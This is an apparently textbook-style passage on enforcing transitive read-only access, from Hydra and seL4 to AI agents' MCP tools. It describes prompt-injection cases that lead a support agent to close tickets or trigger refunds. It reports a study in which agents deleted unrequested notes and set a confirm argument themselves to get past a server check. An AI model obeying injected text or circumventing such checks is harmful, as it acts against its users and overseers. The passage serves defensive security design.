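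In Hydra, removing the put right from a file's capability before passing it to a procedure may not protect the file, because a mechanism called rights amplification can restore the right. Ordinary users can't access a file's contents directly and have to call procedures belonging to the file's subsystem, the code that defines files. When such a procedure receives a capability for a file, the kernel can give it a stronger one, with the rights it needs to work on the contents. The caller therefore can't be sure which rights the procedure will end up with.

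Hydra therefore has a separate modify right, which follows three rules:

- Every kernel call that changes an object requires the modify right in addition to its specific right, so `Putdata` requires both the put right and the modify right.
- Amplification can't restore the modify right. The stronger capability has it only if the caller's capability had it too.
- If a program loads a capability through one that lacks the modify right, the kernel removes the modify right from the loaded copy.

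The last rule makes the restriction transitive. If a program starts with a capability that lacks the modify right, every capability it loads by following that one from object to object will also lack the right. The kernel can apply the rule regardless of what the objects are for, because they all have the same structure and every load goes through the kernel.

In Cohen and Jefferson's example, a user wants to list a Datafile that took her a long time to build. She hears that a bug in the `Datafile-List` procedure may fill the file with zeros. She can't make a backup, because `Datafile-Copy` may have the same bug. Instead, she removes the modify right from her capability and passes the weakened capability to `Datafile-List`.

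The procedure amplifies the capability, opens the Datafile and loads capabilities for the Data objects that hold the text. None of these capabilities has the modify right, so if the bug makes the procedure try to write zeros, the kernel call fails. This protects the user even if she doesn't know that a Datafile is made of smaller objects.

However, `Datafile-List` may already have its own capability for the same Datafile with the modify right, and weakening the user's capability doesn't affect that one. Hydra handles this by also removing the modify right from the user's capability for the procedure. When the user calls `Datafile-List` through this weakened capability, the kernel removes the modify right from every capability the procedure brings with it. The procedure can then change only objects it creates during the call and objects the user passes to it with the modify right.

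The protection also prevents useful changes. Compacting the file before listing it might make later calls faster, but `Datafile-List` can't do this without the modify right. It could compact a copy, but that wouldn't improve the original. It could also require the modify right, but users would then have to decide whether to trust it. Cohen and Jefferson acknowledge that they have "traded subsystem generality for protection".

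### KeyKOS and EROS

KeyKOS, a commercial system that ran production applications from January 1983, uses a similar solution based on different types of capability, called keys. It stores data in pages and keys in 16-slot nodes. A fetch key lets its holder copy keys out of a node but not put any in. Hardy (1985), in *KeyKOS Architecture*, explains that this is still too strong for read-only access to a tree of nodes, because the holder could fetch an ordinary node key from the top node and use it to change a node further down.

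KeyKOS therefore also has sense keys. A sense key works like a fetch key, except that the kernel weakens each key before delivering it:

| Key in the slot | What the holder of a sense key receives |
|---|---|
| node key, fetch key or sense key | a sense key to the same node |
| page key | a read-only key to the same page |
| segment key, for a range of memory | a segment key that can't call the segment's keeper |
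| number key, or a key to one of a few harmless kernel utilities | the same key |
| any other key, including one for calling a program | a null key, which gives access to nothing |

The rule for segments closes a less obvious route. When a program tries to use a missing part of a segment, the kernel calls another program, known as a keeper. With an ordinary segment key, a program could trigger this call just by trying to read.

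Hardy wrote that he knew of no earlier capability system with a read-only key to a whole structure, but Cohen and Jefferson had described an equivalent ten years before. The two systems treat programs differently, however. Hydra lets the holder of a weakened capability call a procedure, because each call runs in a new environment and the kernel can strip the procedure's own capabilities while setting it up. A KeyKOS program usually keeps its memory and keys between calls, and a call might cause it to change something, so the holder of a sense key gets a null key instead of a key to the program.

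EROS, a later redesign of KeyKOS, makes the restriction an attribute called weak. Anything a program fetches through a weak capability becomes both read-only and weak, so the restriction also applies to whatever the program fetches through that. Marking a capability read-only, by contrast, protects only the object it names. *Thinking About Capabilities*, a set of lecture slides (Shapiro, 2004), compares this problem to a constant object in C++ that contains a pointer to something changeable.

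### Why user-written services get no such guarantee

In October 2005, Marcus Brinkmann asked on a mailing list what would happen if somebody introduced a new object type whose "read only" capability still allowed write operations. Shapiro (2005) replied in *Re: instance and instantiator* that the weak restriction can't extend to new object types, because the kernel can't determine which of them to trust. A program needs an endpoint capability to send a message to a process, but if it fetches one through a weak capability, it receives a void capability, which is useless.

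Two weeks later, in *Re: confinement with endogenous verification ??*, Shapiro stated the general rule that every capability that counts as transitively read-only refers to an object of a type the kernel itself implements. The kernel contains the code for reading a page, so it can guarantee that a read leaves the page unchanged. A user-written service may have a method called `read`, but the kernel only delivers the message, and the service's own code determines what happens in response.

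Shapiro considered letting the kernel recognize certain services as trustworthy but rejected the idea. He expected people to abuse it quickly and thought that "not even a really stupid security evaluation" would pass a system that allowed it. It would also break a rule EROS inherited from its predecessors, that the kernel never relies on ordinary programs for its own correctness.

KeyKOS let users make their own exceptions in a related check. Before starting a new program, a user could ask whether it held any capabilities through which it could leak information, and could list capabilities to ignore, such as those for local printers. Shapiro left this feature out of EROS, partly because of a patent and partly because KeyKOS users had rarely needed it. He later said he was willing to add it, but warned that most people's judgments about what to trust would prove dangerous to them.

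The ticket store is a user-written service, as are most of the tools that AI agents call. If the support agent ran on EROS and looked up the store through a weak capability, it would get a void capability and couldn't read any tickets. The kernel's guarantee is strong, but it covers only kernel objects such as pages and nodes. To give the agent read-only access to tickets, somebody has to write code specific to tickets or have a compiler check the code that uses tickets.

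### Membranes

A membrane is a facet that also wraps every object its methods return. A simple read-only membrane takes only a few lines of JavaScript:

```js
const wrap = x => {
  if (Object(x) !== x) return x;   // numbers, strings
  return harden(Object.fromEntries(
    queriesOf(x).map(n =>
      [n, (...args) => wrap(x[n](...args))])
  ));
};

const F = wrap(store);
```

The store's author has to supply `queriesOf`, a function that lists the query methods for each kind of object. For a store it might return `read` and `search`, for a ticket `getStatus` and `getComments`, and for an array `at` and `includes`. For an unfamiliar object it returns an empty list, so the reader gets an object with none of the original's methods, much like a null key in KeyKOS.

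`F.read(17)` now returns a wrapped ticket, and calling `getComments()` on that ticket returns a wrapped array. The wrapped array has no `push` method, so the attempt to add a comment fails. Each result passes through `wrap`, just as each load in Hydra passes through the kernel.

This version wraps only results, but objects can also reach the reader unwrapped, as arguments to a function that the reader supplies. Suppose the author adds `map` to the list of query methods for arrays, since `map` only builds a new array. JavaScript's `map` calls the reader's function with each element, its position and the array itself.

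```js
F.read(17).getComments()
  .map((text, i, array) => array.push('Resolved by phone'));
```

Here `array` is the unwrapped original, so the reader can write to it. A complete membrane also wraps any function the reader passes in, so that the function receives only wrapped objects.

The membrane also has to record which wrapper belongs to which object. Otherwise, reading the same ticket twice produces two wrappers that look like different tickets. And if the reader passes a wrapped ticket back to the store, the membrane has to replace it with the original, or the store can't match it to the ticket it holds.

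A membrane can extend read-only access to user-written objects, which EROS's kernel could not do. But as with an ordinary facet, someone still has to judge what each listed method does.

### Letting the compiler check

A compiler can enforce transitive read-only access without wrapping anything. Javari, an extension of Java that Matthew Tschantz and Michael Ernst presented in 2005, adds the keyword `readonly`:

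```java
void summarise(readonly Ticket t) {
    t.comments.add("Resolved");   // compile error
}
```

Reading a field through a `readonly` reference gives another `readonly` reference, and the compiler rejects writes through either. Programmers can exempt individual fields, such as one that stores a result for reuse. This allows the kind of housekeeping that Hydra prevented, but the compiler doesn't check whether changes to the exempt fields matter.

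An experimental feature of Scala 3 goes further by tracking which capabilities each piece of code may use. *LACUNA* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write code to fill gaps in programs, gives the example of a function that writes a string to a file `f`. Its type is `String ->{f} Unit`, and the braces contain its capture set, which lists every capability the function might use. If a function's type has an empty capture set, the compiler rejects any use of a capability inside the function.

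A capture set of this kind doesn't show whether the function reads the file or writes to it. *System Capybara* (Xu, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026) adds that distinction. If a function only reads the size of a buffer `buf`, its capture set contains `buf.rd`, for read-only use. If it also writes to the buffer, the set contains `buf`. Code may use a writable reference wherever a function expects a read-only one, but not the other way round.

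Scala's *Stateful Capabilities*, a chapter of the language's documentation, shows what programmers have to write. They mark each method that changes its object with the word `update`, and a caret after a type asks for full access. For tickets, this might look as follows:

```scala
class Comments extends Mutable:
  private var last = ""
  def latest: String = last
  update def add(s: String): Unit = last = s

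class Ticket extends Mutable:
  val comments: Comments^ = Comments()

def summarise(t: Ticket): String =
  t.comments.add("Resolved")    // error
  t.comments.latest             // allowed
```

The `comments` field has full access to its list, but `summarise` takes a plain `Ticket` rather than a `Ticket^`, so `t` is read-only. Scala treats `t.comments` as read-only too, because the code reaches it through `t`. The compiler also checks the methods themselves, so if the author of `Comments` forgot to write `update` before `add`, it would reject the assignment inside `add`. This improves on `queriesOf`, which accepts whatever the author lists.

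Xu and colleagues state their rules in a simplified language that has no such fields, only cells that can hold references to other cells. Reading a cell through a read-only reference can therefore return a writable reference to another cell. Hydra would have removed the write permission from the returned reference. In Capybara, the reference's type names the capability behind it, and code that writes through the reference must have that capability in its own capture set. The write is still possible, but it shows up in the type of any function that performs it.

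Read-only references don't stop a function from changing the same object through another reference. Scala's separation checking deals with one version of this problem. Scala's documentation gives the example of a function that multiplies two matrices and stores the result in a third:

```scala
def multiply(a: Matrix, b: Matrix, c: Matrix^): Unit
```

`multiply` only reads `a` and `b`, so they may be the same matrix. But the compiler rejects a call in which `c` is the same matrix as either, because `multiply` would then overwrite a matrix it is supposed to only read.

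The feature has gaps. The mutable collections in Scala's standard library don't support it yet, so it wouldn't protect a ticket that kept its comments in an ordinary `ListBuffer`. Programmers can also turn off the check for a field by marking it `@untrackedCaptures`, much like Javari's exemptions. The rules forbid using a pattern match to turn a reference of a harmless-looking type back into one with `update` methods, but according to the documentation, the compiler doesn't enforce this yet. Such a match resembles the Java cast that recovers a hidden setter.

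It's unclear how much work converting existing code would take. *What's in the Box* (2025) reports that adding capture checking to a large part of Scala's standard library meant changing about 3% of the lines. But that figure covers capture sets in general, and Xu and colleagues say they haven't measured how much work it takes to add their own annotations.

### Returning a copy or a frozen object

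The store could also avoid giving out live tickets at all:

| What `read` returns | Work for each read | Does the reader see later changes? |
|---|---|---|
| a ticket behind a membrane | one wrapper for every object the reader reaches | yes |
| a reference that the compiler treats as read-only | none while the program runs | yes |
| a deep copy | copying every object the ticket leads to | no |
| a frozen ticket | none, once it is frozen | no, because nobody can change it |

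A deep copy duplicates the ticket, its comment list and everything else it refers to. The reader can do anything to the copy without affecting the store, so nobody has to decide which methods are safe. A model that receives the result of a tool call as text also gets a copy, and has no array to `push` to. The problem with nested objects arises when a program, perhaps one an agent wrote, runs with a reference to F.

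Deep copies can be large. If a ticket refers to a customer, and the customer record refers to all of that customer's other tickets, one read might copy hundreds of objects. A shallow copy is smaller but shares its nested objects with the original. Hydra's `Copy` call makes shallow copies and keeps them safe by limiting the rights the copier gets. Hydra actually split the job of the modify right between two rights, one for changing an object and one that kept loaded capabilities from losing their rights. Someone who copies an object without either right gains the first for the copy but not the second. They can rearrange the copy but can't change anything it shares with the original.

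KeyKOS reduces the work of copying by delaying it. Its virtual copy segments, which rely on sense keys, require work only in proportion to the number of pages that somebody later modifies.

Any copy can go out of date. If a customer withdraws a complaint a minute after the support agent reads it, the agent's summary will still include it. That hardly matters for a weekly report, but an agent that is about to reply to the customer should read the ticket again. With a live reference, a ticket can change while a program is halfway through reading it, so the program might see the old status next to a new comment that contradicts it.

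If nobody can change an object, readers can safely share the original. Hydra lets an object's creator freeze it, but only after freezing everything in its capability list, so nested objects can't change either. Cohen and Jefferson recommend freezing compilers, because users suffer when somebody breaks the only working version. A new version of a frozen compiler has to be a separate object, so the old one stays available.

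Xu and colleagues describe a Scala function that freezes a buffer without copying it. The function consumes the buffer, which means the compiler rejects any later use of the old references to it, including the owner's. The result is read-only, so no writable reference remains. This works well for data that a program builds once and then only reads, but less well for the ticket store, because support staff need to keep adding comments. Their rules also don't allow a program to consume one part of a shared structure directly, so the store would have to copy ticket 17 before freezing it.

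## How far the limit on change can be proved

To find out what a read-only agent can change, one can draw a graph of who can influence what. Each program and each object is a point, and an arrow runs from X to Y if X can directly affect Y. A program that writes to a file has an arrow to the file. A program that reads the file has an arrow from it, because the contents affect what the program does next. A method call usually creates arrows in both directions, since the call affects the object and the reply affects the caller. The support company's graph looks like this:

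```
A <--> F <--> T
A ---> S ---> B <--> R
```

If no path leads from A to an object, A can't change that object. If a path exists, whether A can change it depends on what the programs along the path do.

The arrows can change, because programs pass references to each other. But they can pass them only along existing arrows, so an analyst can work out in advance which new arrows might appear and add them before looking for paths.

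### Two bounds

Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to set an upper limit on a program's authority. An arrangement-only bound is based only on the references, with the assumption that every program will do anything its references permit. It can reliably rule out some changes, but the program may or may not be able to make the rest. A partially behavioral bound can rule out some of those remaining changes because it also uses what is known about how some of the programs behave.

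They recommend reasoning about possible adversaries from arrangement alone, and relying on a program's behavior only when one has good reason to think one understands it. They attribute the mistaken claims about revocation and one-way communication to thirty years of security research that used only the arrangement. From arrangement alone, for example, one cannot rule out that a caretaker will hand over the object it is meant to guard.

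In the support company, A runs on a language model and reads text written by strangers, so it counts as a possible adversary. F is a few lines of code that anyone can read.

### What the support agent can change

A's write authority may include T, S, B and R, judging from the arrangement alone. A can post to S directly. F holds a reference that permits every operation on T, and nothing in the graph rules out F closing a ticket whenever A asks. Nothing rules out B emptying the account whenever a certain word appears in S, either.

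The arrangement also limits which permissions A could acquire. F might give A its reference to T, which would let A write to T directly. Whether A could acquire R depends on what S can carry. If S carries only text, B has no way to send A anything. If messages could contain references, A could post a reference to one of its own objects, and B could pass R to A by calling that object with R as an argument.

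Suppose somebody reads F's code and finds that it forwards only `read` and `search`. This removes T from A's write authority, provided that those two methods change nothing in the store and return only text. Suppose also that the code that makes B's payments pays for each ticket only once, and never more than 50 dollars. R stays in A's write authority, but only up to that limit.

| What is known | What A may be able to change |
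|---|---|
| who holds which reference | T, S, B, and R without limit |
| also, F forwards only `read` and `search`, which are harmless | S, B, and R without limit |
| also, B's payment code pays at most 50 dollars per ticket | S, B, and R up to 50 dollars per ticket |

The limit on R is weaker than it looks because B holds no reference to F or T and so can't check whether a ticket exists. If A posts a thousand invented ticket numbers, B may pay out 50,000 dollars. To limit the total, the payment code would need a daily maximum or a list of real tickets.

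The 50-dollar rule also has to be written in ordinary code. If B is a language model and the rule is a sentence in its instructions, we know no more about B's behavior than about A's, and R is again exposed without limit.

The company could instead remove an arrow. If B read its refund requests from a channel that A can't post to, and nothing else connected A to B, then R would drop out of the first row of the table without anyone having to read any code.

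People who trust different programs can do this calculation separately. The finance department may know B's payment code well but not know who wrote F. It can treat F as hostile and still conclude that R loses at most 50 dollars per ticket. The same limit applies to customers, who can influence R by writing a ticket that A reads and summarizes for B.

### Undecidability and the take-grant model

This calculation was easy because the graph is small and the rules for passing references are simple. But in 1976 Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman considered systems with arbitrary rules for adding and removing access rights, and proved that no algorithm can determine for all such systems whether a program could ever obtain a particular right. Some sets of rules let the table of rights simulate any computer program, so an algorithm that worked for every system would solve the halting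 problem.

Miller and Shapiro write that the proof shows it's possible, and "depressingly easy", to design rules that make the calculation undecidable. They note that people often take the proof to mean the calculation is never possible, and they list three protection systems for which researchers had proved that it is possible.

In the take-grant model, which dates from the 1970s, an algorithm can always work out how far rights can spread. *A Practical Formal Model for Safety Analysis in Capability-Based Systems*, by Spiessens and Van Roy, describes a version in which each capability carries some combination of take, grant, read and write rights. The take right over Bob lets Alice copy any of his capabilities, and the grant right lets her give him any of hers. The read and write rights move information but no capabilities. Programs can keep creating new programs, but rights spread as far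 as they ever can once each original program has created one, so the algorithm needs to consider only a limited number of cases.

Matt Bishop and Lawrence Snyder's 1979 work on the model covers indirect transfers of information. If A can write to S and B can read S, then B can in effect read from A, and A can in effect write to B, although neither has any right over the other. Bishop and Snyder called such transfers de facto, unlike the de jure transfers that the rights allow. Miller and Shapiro adapted their distinction between authority and permission from this one.

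The take-grant model can't represent a read-only facet well. Its programs are either active, using every right they have, or passive, using none. F has to be active because it calls T, so in the model it also writes to T, which gives the result in the first row of the table. Spiessens and Van Roy had the same problem with the caretaker, which they could represent only as a group of smaller parts that looked nothing like the real code.

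They therefore added more detail about behavior. Their first attempt gave each program eight yes-or-no properties, such as whether it might start a call to send data. The resulting 256 kinds of program were still too few for many practical problems. A later version describes how a program treats each of the others it deals with. F needs this kind of description because it matters that F sends T fewer kinds of request than A might send to F.

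### A proof about a read-only wrapper

The claim that F's code only reads can itself be proved. In *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (2017), Swasey, Garg and Dreyer proved such a claim about the simplest possible facet, a function called `readonly` that takes a memory location and returns another function that reads that location. They asked what must be true of the location before its owner can safely give the reading function to unknown code.

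Their answer uses the idea of a low value, short for low-integrity, which is one that is safe to share because no code can extract a direct reference to private memory from it. Numbers are always low. A pair is low if both its parts are. A function is low if, whenever someone calls it with a low value, it returns only low values. The specification of `readonly` is:

```
∀ℓ.  {⊤} !ℓ {x. lowval x}  ⇒  {⊤} readonly ℓ {f. lowval f}
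```

Here `ℓ` is a location and `!ℓ` reads it. `{P} e {x. Q}` means that if P is true when `e` starts, then no assertion fails while `e` runs, and if `e` finishes with the value `x`, Q is true. `⊤` is a condition that always holds. In words, if reading the location always gives a low value, then the wrapper is low and its owner can share it.

The condition on the left rules out the mistake that broke Agoric's facet when its creator stored the writer in the variable. It also rules out a ticket store whose `read` method returns the live array of comments.

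Swasey and colleagues then apply the wrapper in a small program. In JavaScript it would be roughly:

```js
const useTwo = () => {
  let r = 2;
  const w = () => r;
  const use = () => { assert(r === 2); };
  return [use, w];
};
```

Unknown code receives both functions and may call them as often as it likes. A general theorem, called robust safety, guarantees that the assertion will never fail. It applies to a program `e` placed inside a surrounding program `C` under these conditions:

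- `e` is closed, meaning that it uses no variables defined elsewhere.
- Someone has proved that `e` returns only low values, with no failed assertions along the way.
- `C` contains no memory locations and no assertions of its own.
- The combined program starts with empty memory.

In that case no assertion in `e` ever fails, whatever else `C` contains. `C` may run several threads at once, pass nonsense as arguments or crash. Swasey and colleagues checked the whole proof with Coq, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument.

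Robust safety protects whatever property has been proved about `e`, which need not be that the data stays the same. If `useTwo` also returned a setter, a caller could store 3 and make the assertion fail, so there could be no proof. But if the assertion were merely that `r` holds a number, a setter that accepted only numbers would be fine. A proof for the ticket store would have to start from a precise statement of what must stay true, for instance that only staff change a ticket's status.

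The same paper covers membranes and caretakers. Stefan and Mitchell had exploited the gap between check and call in a distributed version of the caretaker, and the paper's caretaker uses a lock to close that gap.

The proof applies to a small language designed for it, in which source code can't mention a memory address. Java with reflection would not meet the proof's conditions.

### seL4's integrity theorem

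seL4 is a capability-based operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines, used in aircraft, cars and defence systems. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proves that a program running on seL4 can change only what a written policy allows and can't gain authority beyond that policy.

The policy is a graph much like the one above. Whoever designs the system groups its objects into components and draws arrows between them, labelled with rights such as read, write, send and receive. When a program calls the kernel, its component is the subject, and the system goes from a state s0 to a state s1. With p for the policy, the two theorems are:

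```
pas_refined p s0  ⇒  integrity p s0 s1
pas_refined p s0  ⇒  pas_refined p s1
```

The condition `pas_refined p s0` requires that all authority that exists in the state appear in the policy, and that the policy be well-formed for the subject. `integrity p s0 s1` means that every difference between the two states is one that the policy allows the subject to make. For example, the subject may change anything in its own component, write to memory for which it has the write right, or deliver a message to a program that is waiting for one. By the second theorem, `pas_refined` still holds after the call, so both theorems also apply to the next call by the same subject.

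The policy must be well-formed, which rules out some designs. The subject must not have full control of another component, since it could then make that component act on its behalf. If one component can send capabilities to another, the policy must give each full control of the other, which in practice means treating them as one. The theorems also assume that the running thread belongs to the subject, along with certain basic facts about the kernel that an earlier proof established.

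Each theorem covers a single step. While A is running, the kernel won't let it touch T's memory. But A can send F a message, and when F calls T, F is the subject. Finding everything A can bring about still requires following the arrows and examining F's code.

Sewell and colleagues combine the two kinds of reasoning in the same way. Their example is a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks with different security classifications. Its router is a complete copy of Linux, whose millions of lines of code nobody could verify. The policy and the theorem limit what the router can do, so nobody has to read its code. A small manager program sets up the router and has enough authority to break the policy, so its code needs a separate proof.

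The integrity proof took about ten person-months and revealed no errors in the kernel. An earlier proof had revealed a few errors in the specification, involving rights that made little sense, such as read-only access to a thread. The developers removed those rights.

Later work extended the proofs to other hardware. Proofcraft (2026), a verification company, finished the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm processors in April 2025 and the matching proof for reading, called confidentiality, in August 2026. Barry (2026), who works there, notes that this required new techniques because some data stays in the processor's registers when the kernel switches between programs. Large gaps remain. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists no integrity proof for 64-bit x86, the type of processor in most servers. According to Heiser's *seL4* (2026), the proofs also cover only a single processor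 core.

Proofs on this scale used to take too much work for ordinary software. The first proof that seL4's code matches its specification took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of C, according to Heiser. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Proving a property of something as small as F should now be quite feasible, though someone still has to choose the property.

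### Hardware, covert channels and people

A proof about a kernel's code relies on other things working as expected. According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, these include a few hundred lines of assembly code, about 1,200 lines that run only at startup, and the hardware. Devices such as network cards can often write to memory without going through the processor. The seL4 proof assumes that such devices are absent or behave properly, so anyone who uses one has to verify its driver as well.

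Faulty hardware can let a program change memory just by reading it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Heiser says "all bets are off" when hardware misbehaves in this way.

The record so far supports both the proofs and the warnings about them. The developers report in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* that nobody has ever found an integrity defect in verified code, but that they have found small defects in every class of unverified code. In July 2026 they fixed a possible crash in the code that manages the processor's cache, code that the proofs assume is correct. The next release, described in the Foundation's *seL4 News*, fixed more problems in code outside the proofs, some of which Anthropic had reported.

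Proofs of this kind also deal mainly with overt channels, the paths of influence that a system's rules provide for, such as posting to S. A covert channel uses something that isn't meant for communication. For example, A could send the ticket store a burst of searches to signal a 1 and stay quiet to signal a 0. Another program that uses the store could read the message by timing its own searches. Even seL4's confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes work on proving that the kernel prevents some timing leaks. That work depends on new guarantees from the hardware.

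Covert channels are a serious problem for keeping secrets, but a smaller one for preventing changes. A's burst of searches doesn't close any tickets itself. To change T through the delays it causes, A would need a partner that has permission to write to T, watches for the delays and acts on them. Ordinary software doesn't do that, but a second agent working with A might. The Foundation lists covert channels as a limitation only of its confidentiality proof.

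Miller and Shapiro's model ends at what they call devices, the objects that connect the computer to the outside world "by unexplained means". A screen is a device, so the model covers A's message as far as the screen, but not the person who reads it.

### Why the proofs apply to language models

The proofs above hold even though nobody can predict everything a language model will do, and a prompt injection may turn it against its user. Robust safety holds for every surrounding program that meets the conditions, and seL4's theorems hold whatever code the subject runs. The harness receives an agent's output as tool calls, and a hostile program could make any sequence of calls that an agent makes. Sewell and colleagues could limit their Linux router without reading its code, and the same approach works for a model whose behavior nobody can work out from its weights.

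The limit also stays the same if the company switches to a more capable model. The new model may be much better at finding a bug in unverified code or a flaw in the hardware, but it can't make F forward a call that F's code doesn't forward.

The proof applies to a real agent only if the agent meets its conditions. Robust safety requires that the surrounding program start with no references to private memory. An agent with a general shell and its user's privileges fails the equivalent condition, because it can reach the ticket store's files without going through F. Passwords can also break the limit. Text gives no access in the object-capability model, but a password does on most real systems, so an agent that finds one in a ticket and has a tool for logging in gains access that the model's access graph doesn't show.

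People can also connect parts of the graph that otherwise have no path between them. Suppose an employee reads A's summary in S, believes a false claim that the customer's problem has gone away, and closes the ticket. F has worked correctly, and every theorem still holds. An analyst could add the employee to the graph, with an arrow from S and another to T. But she has no code to inspect, so the analyst would have to assume that anything she reads in S could affect what she writes to T, and T would be back in A's write authority.

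## Where read-only is enforced in an AI agent's tools

The facet F has so far been a few lines of JavaScript. A company building the support agent today might well connect it to its tickets through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents access to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and the harness passes the model's tool calls on to it. Suppose the company's server offers `search_tickets`, `read_ticket` and `update_ticket`, and keeps the tickets in a Postgres database. The agent is only supposed to read them. One day, because of a misunderstanding or a prompt injection, the model produces this call:

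```json
{ "name": "update_ticket",
  "arguments": { "id": 17, "status": "closed" } }
```

The company could have arranged for any of seven layers to stop it.

| Layer | Who stops the call | Code or instruction | What it depends on | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| instruction in the prompt | the model | instruction | the model obeys, whatever else it reads | neither |
| list of tools | the harness or the server | code | no remaining tool can make the same change | a missing setter |
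| label on the tool | nobody, unless the harness acts on the label | a declaration that code may use | the label is true | neither |
| permission mode | the harness | code | the harness has each tool classified correctly, and the agent can't go around it | a facet |
| tool server | the server's own code | code | that code contains no way to write | a facet |
| credential | the service that accepts it | code | the agent can't get a stronger one | a facet |
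| database or operating system | the database or the kernel | code | the account has the right privileges | a facet |

### An instruction in the prompt

The company could tell the agent never to change a ticket. This takes a minute and prevents many mistakes, but the model has to apply the rule itself, and a prompt injection adds text to the same conversation that could lead it to break the rule.

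In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how readily models follow such text. A user asked an agent to list some notes and delete one of them. The tool that listed the notes also returned an instruction to delete a second note. One of the five models never deleted the second note, but the other four deleted it in 479 of 960 runs. The models were all low-cost, and the experiment didn't test an explicit rule against deleting, so a stronger model with clear instructions might do much better.

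In one version of the test, the server's code blocked any deletion unless the call included `confirm=true`, an argument the model could set itself. Even when the injected text didn't mention this argument, the models included it in 127 of their 169 attempts to delete the second note.

Supabase, a company that hosts Postgres databases, uses both an instruction and code to guard against prompt injection. *Operate with confidence* (Eubank, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts for agents that check a customer's database for problems. The prompts include an instruction to ignore any instructions found in log messages and query results. The setup steps also connect the agent to the database as a read-only user, so the database will reject an update even if the agent follows an injected instruction.

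### The list of tools

The company could instead have the server or the harness leave `update_ticket` off the list of tools that the model receives. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official specification, allows a server to vary its list with the caller's authorization, so a caller with read-only permission might see only the read tools.

A model can still produce a call to a tool that isn't on its list. If the server has no such tool, it returns an error. If the harness only hid the tool from the model, it must also refuse to forward the call. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness whose owner can shorten the list the model sees, while a separate permission check decides whether each call may run.

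If the server still logs in to the database with an account that can write, shortening the agent's tool list is like leaving out a setter. It removes one way to close ticket 17, but the remaining tools may provide another. With a general `run_sql` tool, the model could send the database an `UPDATE` command. With a shell on the same machine, it might find the server's password and connect to the database directly. The support agent has only tools for searching and reading, so the shorter list works well for this agent.

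### MCP's tool annotations

An MCP tool can carry annotations, which are optional labels that describe its behavior. Apart from a display title, there are four, all added in March 2025:

| Annotation | What `true` means | Default | What a harness might do if it is `true` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool doesn't modify its environment | false | skip the request for approval |
| `destructiveHint` | its changes may destroy something, rather than only add to it | true | warn the user first |
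| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false | retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | it deals with outside people or systems | true | treat its output with suspicion |

A harness that follows the defaults treats an unlabelled tool as one that might destroy data. A missing label then leads, at most, to an unnecessary request for the user's approval. These requests can be annoying enough that programmers guard against them. pkg.go.dev documents a check in GitHub's MCP server that finds any tool whose author didn't explicitly set `ReadOnlyHint`. In Go, an unset `ReadOnlyHint` is indistinguishable from `false`, and agents had been asking people to approve harmless reads.

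A false label is worse, because a harness that relies on a read-only label for `update_ticket` will close the ticket without asking anyone. MCP cannot compare a label with the tool's code, so the specification requires harnesses to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The protocol's C# documentation, *Class ToolAnnotations*, adds that a harness should never base decisions about using tools on annotations from untrusted servers.

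When Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, reviewed the original proposal, he asked what use a label is if the harness can't trust it. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, thought harnesses should ignore everything an untrusted server declares, even a tool's title. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each harness decide how much weight to give it.

The Model Context Protocol maintainers defended hints in a blog post in March 2026. A company that runs its own servers has good reason to believe their hints and can use them to decide which calls need approval. Hints can also feed into a policy engine, a program that applies an organization's rules. They needn't be perfect there because the engine can compare them with other evidence. The maintainers encourage server authors to use the existing hints but say "They aren't enforcement". If a proposed annotation is useful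 only when it is true, they would rather put that guarantee in the authorization system or the software that runs the tool.

By that test, `readOnlyHint` is doubtful. The same post acknowledges that a hint from an untrusted server is no basis for action, because the hint's main use is to skip a confirmation. Relying on the hint makes more sense for the support company, which wrote its own ticket server, but a tool that an honest author labels read-only can still write.

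A fixed label also can't accurately describe `run_sql`, which reads or writes depending on the command it receives. An interest group within the Model Context Protocol project is considering annotations that could change from one call to the next, but the group can only make recommendations.

### How many labels are missing or wrong

About half of MCP tools have no annotations, though the figure depends on which servers are counted. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly chose 400 servers from those in the official registry that users install from npm, a library of JavaScript packages. The 195 servers that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. Of these servers, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, 41.5% of tools had no annotations, so studies of popular servers may overstate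 how many tools are annotated.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected 98,291 tools from 4,838 remote servers in July 2026 and found that 74.0% of the tools had at least one hint. But a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and set all four hints on every one. Without that publisher's tools, the figure falls to 52.8%.

Counting the wrong labels is harder, because someone has to compare them with the code. Yao and colleagues used language models to read the code of a sample of tools and identified 269 as destructive. They then calculated that if every harness asked for approval unless a tool's label declared it read-only or non-destructive, the tool would still run without approval in 5.4% of the pairings of a harness with a destructive tool. In those pairings, the tool had one of those labels and its server didn't ask for approval either.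 Including destructive tools that their initial search had missed raised the figure to at least 10.6%.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers with their code and found that 9.93% didn't match. About a quarter of those mismatches were undisclosed side effects, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere. Neither study gives an error rate for `readOnlyHint` itself, but both suggest that a harness shouldn't assume a stranger's server describes its tools correctly.

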